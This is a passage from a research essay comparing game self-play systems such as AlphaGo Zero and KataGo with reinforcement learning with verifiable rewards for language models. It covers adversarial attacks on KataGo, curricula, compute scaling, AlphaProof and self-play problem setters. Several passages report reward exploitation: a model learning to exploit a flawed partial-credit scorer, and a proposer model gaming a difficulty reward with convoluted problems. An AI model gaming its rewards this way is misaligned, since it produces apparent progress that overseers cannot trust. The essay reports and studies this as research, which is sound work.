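Go researchers have since tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, which used 32 simulations per move. But after about 1,150 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network, even when the network used 4,096 simulations per move.

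*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence further and added two of its own. The second was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Simulations per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
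|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries. The program trained for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had practised against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's training compute, beat it 81% of the time. When the program searched more, at 4,096 simulations per move, the new adversary's win rate fell to 4%. Most of the successful attacks still relied on a ring of stones, with variations that a human player could easily handle.

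The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional design as the cause and name self-play as a likely one. An opponent identical to the learner may discourage exploration. They also do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Training against varied opponents, as AlphaStar's designers did, might help, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

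Self-play therefore took KataGo far beyond the best human players without bringing it close to an unbeatable policy, so the two-player guarantee can't explain its strength. The constant supply of even games is a better explanation, so the most important thing RLVR lacks may be problems of the right difficulty rather than an opponent.

### Partial credit for partial success

If that is right, RLVR should be able to surpass its starting policy when training makes success less rare. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on problems the starting model could not solve. Their problem set, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. They turned the game into a small programming language of their own, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one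 family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

The starting model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in this family with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 similar puzzles and tried three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the full set of tests | no progress |
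| Share of the tests that the program passes | some early progress, which stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests first, then pass or fail | below 1% complete solutions for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The graded reward works at the start because it distinguishes between failures. If four of eight programs pass 30% of the tests and the other four pass 50%, a pass-or-fail reward gives all eight 0, so the update is zero. The graded reward has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the normalized advantage is +1 for the better programs and −1 for the worse ones.

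The graded reward alone was not enough, perhaps because it also rewards shortcuts. A program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted, but accepting every robot can never solve the whole problem. The later switch to pass or fail removed the credit for such programs. By then, complete solutions had begun to appear, though rarely. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one complete solution in about half the steps.

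Sun and colleagues compare the sudden rise to grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to handle new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. They made the rise happen sooner by putting recent successful answers back into the training groups, but the model then took longer to become reliable. Showing the model which tests it had failed, so that it could continue its answer, also led to earlier success but made training less stable.

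By the test of equal attempts, this model surpassed its starting policy without a teacher's solutions. However, Qwen3 had only 128 attempts, and with thousands it might have solved a few of these puzzles, just as ProRL's starting model eventually solved the dice puzzles. Its successes were still too rare for plain GRPO to learn from, and the improvement from less than one success in 128 attempts to near certainty is much larger than most RLVR studies report.

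The method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where the graded reward rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Not every easier problem works as preparation, either. Sun and colleagues gave a model some basic training, then trained one copy on pattern-matching puzzles and another on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty. Only the first copy went on to master the target family, which also depends on recognizing patterns.

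The transfer tests used a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. The starting model could already solve some of the basic versions, so training used a pass-or-fail reward throughout. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before. It solved less than 10% of the hardest versions of familiar problems, and its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

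It is easy to give programs partial credit, because a computer can test each one on many inputs. A maths problem with one numerical answer has no such tests. Sun and colleagues suggest scoring guides, step-by-step checkers and theorem provers as substitutes, but DeepSeek's difficulties with scoring partial reasoning show that a model trained with a bad substitute can learn to exploit it.

### A curriculum with a teacher

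*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* introduces boundary-aware curriculum training, which adjusts the problems instead of the reward. In each of three rounds, the researchers first gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and repeated this with three random seeds. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond its reach at 256. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these twenty, and the original model trained briefly to imitate them. It then trained with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that many were hard but enough were still solvable.

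The researchers compared this method with plain RLVR on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives pass@256, in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Starting model | Before training | Plain RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
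| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Plain RLVR's effect varied by model, with a gain of 14 points on one and a loss of 15 on another. Across all five models, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. Curriculum training solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so the trained models failed about 38 that their base models had solved.

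Some of the starting scores look too low. Qwen3 8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for a model of the same name on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Different test conditions, such as a tighter limit on answer length, might explain the gap, in which case some of the gain from training could be adaptation to those conditions.

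The new solutions also depended on the teacher, so reinforcement learning alone did not find them. No model in the comparison trained on the teacher's solutions without the GRPO stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. AlphaGo Zero needed no teacher, because at every stage its own latest version was an opponent it could beat about half the time. Curriculum training requires a search for tasks of suitable difficulty, which takes up to 768 attempts per problem in every round.

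## Training compute and the number of attempts

Curriculum training uses hundreds of attempts per problem to find out what a model should practise. DeepMind and OpenAI gave their game programs far more practice than that, and AlphaGo Zero alone played 29 million games. Language models may improve with training as the game programs did but still be at a much earlier stage, and sharpening may be what happens at that stage. If so, a language model with enough training should surpass its base model even when both get many attempts at each problem.

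### Rollouts, tasks and operations

We can measure practice in rollouts, distinct tasks or arithmetic operations, and the ranking of the systems changes with the measure. The counts in the table below come from five sources. Those for AlphaGo Zero come from the paper by Silver and colleagues, and those for the GRPO run on Qwen2.5 7B come from the paper by Yue and colleagues. The AlphaStar count comes from the *Reporting Summary*, the statistical form that accompanies the main paper, Vinyals (2019). It covers the full games between agents that the team used to analyse its pool of opponents, and training may have involved more.

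The other two sources describe much larger runs on language models. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continue training Nvidia's ProRL model, whose second version had already been trained for 3,000 steps. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours with a recipe they call ScaleRL.

| Training run | Rollouts | Distinct tasks | Network evaluations (estimate) | Source of the counts |
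|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | one game | 1.2 trillion | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | one game | 7 trillion | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaStar | about 130 million games | one game, three races | at least 130 billion | Vinyals |
| GRPO on Qwen2.5 7B | 461,000 answers | 2,000 problems | at most 4 billion | Yue and colleagues |
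| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 25 million answers (estimate) | five families of tasks | at most 200 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| ScaleRL 8B | 15 million answers (estimate) | about 52,000 problems | at most 220 billion | Khatri and colleagues |

A network evaluation is one pass through the network, which means one simulation in a tree search, one action in StarCraft or one token of an answer. The Go figures are based on an assumed 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, and the StarCraft figure on an assumed 1,000 actions per game. The language model figures are calculated as if every answer ran to its length limit, so the true numbers are lower.

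The ProRL row is based on 3,000 steps of 512 problems with 16 answers each. It excludes answers that the training code discarded because all the answers to a problem were right or all were wrong. Late in training the code discarded 59% of answers, so the model may have written about 60 million in all. The ScaleRL row is based on a batch of 2,048 answers, but Khatri and colleagues call them prompts at one point, which would make the total sixteen times as large.

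The GRPO run had 128 problems per step, 8 answers per problem and 450 steps, or about 460,000 rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run had about eleven times as many rollouts and at least 300 times as many network evaluations, so an academic run of this kind gets little practice by the standards of games. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five also had plenty of practice: AlphaZero used 5,000 TPU chips just to generate games, and OpenAI Five trained for ten months. But the second version of ProRL had roughly as many rollouts as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, so it is the best available test of the idea that language models only need more attempts.

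The gap also narrows for small runs when they are compared by operations. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation for training a language model as six operations per parameter per token. If the 461,000 answers averaged 1,000 tokens, training the 7B model on them took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The paper's largest run, on the survival game Craftax, took 10¹⁹ and set a new record on that benchmark. It would have covered roughly 100 billion game observations if its network was the best size according to the paper's fitted formula. The language model was trained on fewer than half a billion tokens with about twice as many operations. A game agent can use its compute to run a small network very often, whereas a language model needs a large network to write sensible text.

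The number of tasks is the hardest to compare. Go has a single starting position, but games diverge within a few moves, and the 4.9 million games contained about 700 million positions, each with its own training target. The GRPO run used each of its 2,000 problems about 230 times, and ScaleRL used each of its problems about 290 times. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that when data are limited, the total volume of training matters more than the number of different problems, and that moderate repetition keeps a model improving. But repetition also led the 7B run to overfit, and its accuracy on the training problems rose far above its accuracy on new ones.

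### What another tenfold buys

In games, strength tends to rise steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues trained agents from random starting policies on Craftax and on Starpilot, a shooting game. Neither game has an opponent, so they created one by giving two agents the same set of game levels and counting a win for whichever scored higher on each. The resulting Elo ratings followed

$$\mathrm{Elo}(C)=d\,\log_{10}C+a$$

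where C is the number of training operations. The slope d was 241 for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax. Ten times the compute therefore gave an agent that would beat its predecessor on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The formula, fitted to small runs, predicted the strength of runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the same kind of regularity for AlphaZero-style programs on board games.

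They also argue against expecting such a law in every environment. In Craftax, the best network size initially fell as compute rose, which they link to a known problem where learning one part of a task delays learning another.

Language models follow a curve that flattens. Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems to

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

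where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level that training approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. For ScaleRL, B is about 2. Three times C_mid then gives 90% of the possible gain, and ten times gives 99%. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

Some of the contrast with games comes from how performance is measured. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, whereas an Elo rating has no upper limit. But in a comparison of recipes, ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 0.61, so the limit of 1 does not fully explain the flattening.

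Some evidence suggests that the base model does not set that ceiling. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and allowing longer answers also raised it. Other evidence suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. All of these figures are average pass rates, so they show how reliable a model can become, but not which problems it could never solve before.

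### More steps, fewer problems solved

ProRL is the usual counterexample to the claim that RLVR only sharpens. According to Khatri and colleagues, its first version trained a 1.5B model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. They say the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. In Yue and colleagues' run, by contrast, pass@256 on the test problems fell as training continued.

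The two projects differ in several ways at once:

- ProRL's second version trained on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. The 7B model trained only on mathematics.
- ProRL penalized distance from a reference policy and periodically reset that reference. The 7B run had no such penalty, so it had nothing to reset.
- ProRL started from a small model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. The 7B run started from a purely pretrained model.

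The resets cannot explain why ProRL did better, because a run without a penalty can already move any distance from its starting model. The variety of training tasks is a better candidate. A distilled model has had much more practice at mathematics than at dice puzzles, where ProRL did much better than its starting model at 32 attempts.

At very large k, however, even ProRL lost ground in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

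ProRL's returns had also diminished by then. Liu and colleagues continued from the 3,000-step model in two ways, one with the original 16 answers per problem and the other with 512, on 64 GPUs:

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 answers per problem | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 answers per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
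| 512 answers per problem | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 answers per problem | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups help because an update can lower the probability of a correct choice that the group doesn't contain. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from too few attempts per problem. Their gains are small, however. The run in the last row took about 11,000 GPU-hours for 1.3 points in mathematics. Because the scores are averages, the gains may also reflect sharpening alone.

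*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why extra training can reduce the range of problems a model solves. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, from 23% to 40%, while raising the rate from 12.5% to 90% leaves pass@256 near 100%. One success in a group of eight answers suggests a rate of about 12.5%, so nearly every update in ordinary RLVR goes to a problem where pass@256 is already near its maximum. These updates barely improve pass@256 but still narrow the policy.

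Qwen2.5-Math 7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or roughly 1.1 million answers. The last 15 epochs used three quarters of the compute, but over that period average pass@1 on Minerva and Olympiad problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model, mostly early in training, solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these gains must be luck, since two batches of attempts from the same model would also differ. Losses outnumbered gains as training went on.

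In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group, but their version gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and pushes its probability down, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their full method, which builds on the same idea, gave these results at 256 attempts:

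| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Updates mainly on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The method matched the base model's 78.5% on Olympiad problems and beat it by 0.2 points on Minerva. Its ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. I think these results are good evidence that using the same compute differently prevents the loss of coverage, but weak evidence that it increases coverage.

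Two further studies suggest that the outcome depends on the starting policy and the kind of update. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32, perhaps because imitation had left little to discover. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account in which coverage can both shrink and grow. It recommends training for longer but updating only on the relatively bad answers, which largely preserved the base model's variety. Ordinary GRPO gives credit to every line of a successful answer, including mistakes the model later corrected.

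### One bit per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning on language models is an inherently inefficient use of compute. He compares how much information training provides per token. In pretraining, the next token of a text carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RLVR, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For long agentic tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord estimates that RL is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining overall.

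He cautions that these are upper limits and that a model may not learn all the information available. He adds that graded rewards can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about whether the model solved its task is probably worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment.

The same arithmetic applies to Go. AlphaGo Zero ran about 240,000 network evaluations per game and received one bit at the end, or 0.000004 bits per evaluation. That is about 24 times less than Ord's figure for a 10,000-token answer. A Go network takes much less compute to run than a frontier language model, so the two may receive roughly the same information per operation. Go's tree search also used the rules to produce a training target for every move, so the result was not the only signal. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its starting policy despite the low rate of information from outcomes. Ord's explanation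 is that reinforcement learning teaches a narrow task in great depth but gives little breadth. This fits the game programs and suggests that a language model needs rewards across a wide range of tasks to improve generally.

### Estimates for the largest systems

Developers disclose little about the compute behind their commercial models, though DeepSeek is an exception. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without imitation, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite developers' statements that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

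In a second paper from November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the effect of such increases from the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more compute to answer AIME problems raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By this estimate, training compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in answering compute. The training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

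The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining, and another tenfold increase raises it to 2. The next raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times the previous total. Ord infers from a chart in xAI's launch video that by July 2025 Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. These are an outsider's estimates and may well be out of date.

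Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its original chart, the chart has few points, and better algorithms can make the curve steeper. ScaleRL's curve, for example, rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, although at much lower compute. Ord's argument about information also does not by itself explain the shallower slope. If reinforcement learning yielded a constant 10,000 times less information than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic scale would shift to the right but keep the same slope. A shallower slope requires the efficiency to fall as training proceeds, which can happen if the answers get longer.

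Epoch AI claims that reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they could not do before, however much compute they used when answering, including many of the long software tasks in tests by the research organization METR. That would mean surpassing the starting policy, not just sharpening it. The claim is plausible, since a model that cannot keep a long task on course will rarely finish one by luck. But Epoch AI gives no pass@k comparison, and only the developers have the base models needed to make one.

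### Distance and direction

Compute explains much of how much training improves a policy. Game ratings rise with each tenfold increase in compute, and AlphaGo Zero's longer run, which also used a larger network, produced a much stronger player. Language models' pass rates rise predictably with compute until they approach a ceiling. Short academic runs therefore probably understate the average accuracy RLVR can achieve.

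Training compute explains much less about whether a policy surpasses its starting point than about how far it moves from it. The second version of ProRL had about as many rollouts as AlphaGo Zero, yet it lost more questions than it gained at 8,192 attempts. The 7B models steadily lost coverage during training, whereas they should have gained it if they were at an early point on AlphaGo Zero's curve. Larger models might behave differently, but only their developers can check.

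Some systems surpassed their starting policies with little compute or relatively few attempts. QZero did so using seven consumer graphics cards. Sun and colleagues' puzzle model, which was at first rewarded for partial solutions, did so in roughly 350,000 attempts, fewer than the 461,000 in the GRPO run that lost coverage.

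## Language models trained under game-like conditions

AlphaGo Zero learned with exact rules, a search that found better moves than its network chose alone, and opponents of its own strength. Ordinary RLVR has a program that checks answers, but it lacks such a search and a steady flow of problems at the right difficulty. Several research groups have added some of the missing conditions when training language models. If one of these conditions explains why self-play surpassed its starting policies, a language model trained with it should solve problems that its starting policy fails to solve in the same number of attempts.

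### AlphaProof: search over proofs that a computer checks

DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to repeating the AlphaZero setup with text. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof consists of short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a one-player game. The position is the list of assumptions and unproved goals, and a move is one tactic. The player loses one point per tactic, so the shortest proof scores highest.

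Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof then counts only the longest branch. If one subgoal takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the position is worth −5, whereas adding the branches would give −8. This scoring favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

A network with 3 billion parameters takes a proof position, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's uses both outputs. When DeepSeek tried tree search for R1, it had difficulty judging unfinished reasoning. Lean removes much of that difficulty because each tactic is one step, and a finished proof labels every position along it with the exact number of tactics left.

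A tactic in Lean is a string of text, however, so AlphaProof's search can't list every possible move. It tries only tactics that the network proposes, with extra samples at important points in the tree. The search therefore depends more heavily than a Go program's on what its policy can already write.

Before reinforcement learning, Hubert and colleagues pretrained that policy's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. The fair comparison is therefore again with the 2016 AlphaGo.

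The next obstacle was the supply of problems. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but proving one theorem rarely leads to the starting point of another. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. Some translations were wrong, but even those were precise statements that AlphaProof could train on. For each statement, AlphaProof chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and it learned from success at either.

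This arrangement has something in common with an evenly matched game. If the program could only try to prove statements, it would learn nothing from a false one, because every attempt would fail. When it may also try to disprove them, a false statement can produce a success. The success rate won't necessarily be one half, because the program may find neither a proof nor a disproof. A scheduling program also adjusted how much computation each problem received.

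The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues tested agents from different stages of training on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The final agent solved about 30% of them with only 300 simulations per problem, a level earlier agents could not reach even with far more search.

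In most of the RLVR studies, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given more attempts, but AlphaProof's weaker policies did not catch up when given more search. This result comes from one training run, and a simulation is a smaller unit than a complete attempt at a proof. It is still strong evidence that AlphaProof surpassed its earlier policies, because the comparison tests whether more search can make up for a weaker policy. The result doesn't show that tree search was the cause, because AlphaProof also had exact checking and 80 million problems, against 2,000 in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run.

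For problems that search can't solve, AlphaProof has another method, test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on them. The adapted network then searches for a proof of the original. The table gives the share of problems solved, in per cent, on past IMO problems (without geometry) and on a held-out set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

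| Method | Compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues argue that training on variants often finds proofs that more search alone would not. The table supports this only weakly, since the longest training used 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search. On IMO problems, each tenfold increase in compute added about 4 points between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, and about 5 points between 12 hours of search and 500 days of training. On Putnam problems, the figures are 4.5 and 5.6. Training on variants would have a much larger advantage if search stopped improving after 12 hours, but the table doesn't include longer searches.

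### Learning games from a stronger program

If language models can learn from search over proofs, they might also learn to play Go, which general models play very badly. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 positions analysed with KataGo, counting an answer as correct if it was among KataGo's candidate moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, scored 34.3%, while a network built to imitate human beginners scored 67.4%.

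The researchers trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of their own model, LoGos, in two stages. They took 10 million positions from Go games by strong amateurs and professionals and had KataGo suggest moves, likely continuations and winning chances for each. They used a fixed template to turn this analysis into written reasoning, then trained the base models on these texts, Go commentary, and worked solutions in mathematics and programming.

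In the other stage, the model wrote its own analysis of a position and ended with a move and an estimate of the winning chance. The GRPO reward was based on KataGo's ranking of the moves. The best move earned up to 1, the second and third up to 0.8, and the fourth to tenth up to 0.6, with deductions for a poor estimate or a weaker move. For example, the third-best move earned about 0.73 if its winning chance was 5 points below the best move's and the model estimated that chance correctly.

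| Model | Agreement with KataGo's candidate moves |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B, before any Go training | 1.4% and 1.5% |
| After imitation of KataGo's analysis | 60–70% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.1% and 88.6% |
| Network that imitates top amateurs and professionals | 87.8% |

LoGos learned from a stronger program at both stages and never trained by playing itself. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not have to discover which moves were good, because a program that already played far better than any human graded every move.

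The gain from reinforcement learning alone looks like sharpening when measured one move at a time. A policy that finds an acceptable move 65% of the time would find at least one in a set of four tries about 98% of the time, if the tries were independent. The difference is much larger over a whole game. In 75 moves, the starting policy would choose about 26 that KataGo did not list, and the trained policy about 9. By becoming more reliable at each move, a policy can therefore win games against opponents it could hardly ever have beaten before.

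Ma and colleagues also ran GRPO without the imitation stage, starting from general models. Accuracy improved, but none of the four models reached the beginner's 67.4%. The models already trained on long reasoning did worse than the ordinary instruction-following ones. In a third test, the imitation data contained only KataGo's chosen move, without the written analysis, and the model stayed below 50% even after reinforcement learning. With this recipe, what a policy learned before reinforcement learning set a practical limit on how much it could improve.

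Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to professional players. Their benchmark measures agreement with KataGo, and training rewarded the same thing, so the benchmark probably overstates the model's strength somewhat. However, they found a correlation of 0.92 between benchmark scores and Elo ratings from games among several models. Strong amateurs who reviewed LoGos's answers judged 96.5% of the moves correct but only a little over half of the explanations. So even when a move is good, the written reasoning does not reliably explain why.

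Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, also use game programs as teachers, but look for gains outside the games. They trained a separate network for each of four small board games, including Connect4 and a simplified Othello, using self-play and tree search much as AlphaZero did. A program then turned the search records into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows the consequences of each.

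The language model learned from these texts without playing against itself. In the better of two methods, it wrote its own answer, and a frozen teacher model that could see the search record showed which tokens it should have preferred. Qwen3 4B Base improved on 15 games that were not part of the training and on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3 4B Base | Wins in new games | Mean mathematics score |
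|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 24.1 |
| Moves from a simple rule-following program | 35% | 33.9 |
| Records from self-play search | 45% | 36.6 |

The rule-following program did no search, yet its moves produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice at reading a problem and answering in the required format. The 10-point advantage of search in new games could easily be chance, because all four win rates that Molfetta and colleagues report for this model are multiples of five, which would fit as few as 20 games per condition. The gains in mathematics were much smaller for models that had already learned to answer questions. Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on went from 74.9 to 75.0, and Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly.

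Neither project shows a language model surpassing its starting policy through self-play. Both show that a language model can learn from a stronger game program, as smaller models learned mathematics from R1's written solutions.

### Models that set their own problems

Noam Brown objected that in mathematical self-play, a model rewarded for posing hard questions would pose useless ones. Several groups tried self-play anyway. In Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play, one model both proposes tasks and solves them. R-Zero splits these roles between two models that start from the same base model. All three reward the proposer mainly for tasks of suitable difficulty, measured by how often the solver succeeds.

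Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, list these systems among the methods that reward problems only for difficulty. They argue that such methods plateau because the proposer learns to exploit its reward by writing artificially complicated problems that the solver sometimes fails but learns little from. Their own method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a judge of problem quality.

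SPADE, a method from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, extends the idea from single problems to small interactive worlds written in Python. The table compares both with AlphaProof's training on variants:

| | AlphaProof at test time | SGS | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tasks | a fixed Gemini model | a second copy of the model, which also learns | the same model in another role |
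| Who checks the answers | Lean | Lean | a program that the task-setter writes |
| What discourages useless tasks | the task-setter has no reward to exploit | a frozen judge scores relevance and clarity | the reward depends on whether a hint helps |
| Test against the starting policy with many attempts | longer search | sampling without training | none among the main results |

SGS works on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. The solver, the proposer and the judge all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, a model already trained for Lean by large-scale reinforcement learning. In each round, the proposer writes a simpler, related statement for each problem the solver has not yet solved. The solver then makes eight attempts at each problem, old and new, and Lean checks them. The solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

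The proposer's reward is a product of two scores:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

Let s be the share of attempts that solve the new problem. R_solve is 1 − s, except that it drops to zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the round. R_guide comes from the judge, which rates how useful the new problem would be for the original (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it contains redundant assumptions (0 or 1):

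$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

If the complexity rating is 3 or 4, R_guide is zero and the statement earns no reward, whatever its solve rate. Suppose the solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts, and the judge gives it 4 for relevance and 0 for both faults. The reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

When Bailey and colleagues ran the training without the judge, more than 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with under 10% in the original set. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems were a close equivalent in Lean of Brown's 30-digit multiplications. The solver could prove more of them, which gave it more data to learn from, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

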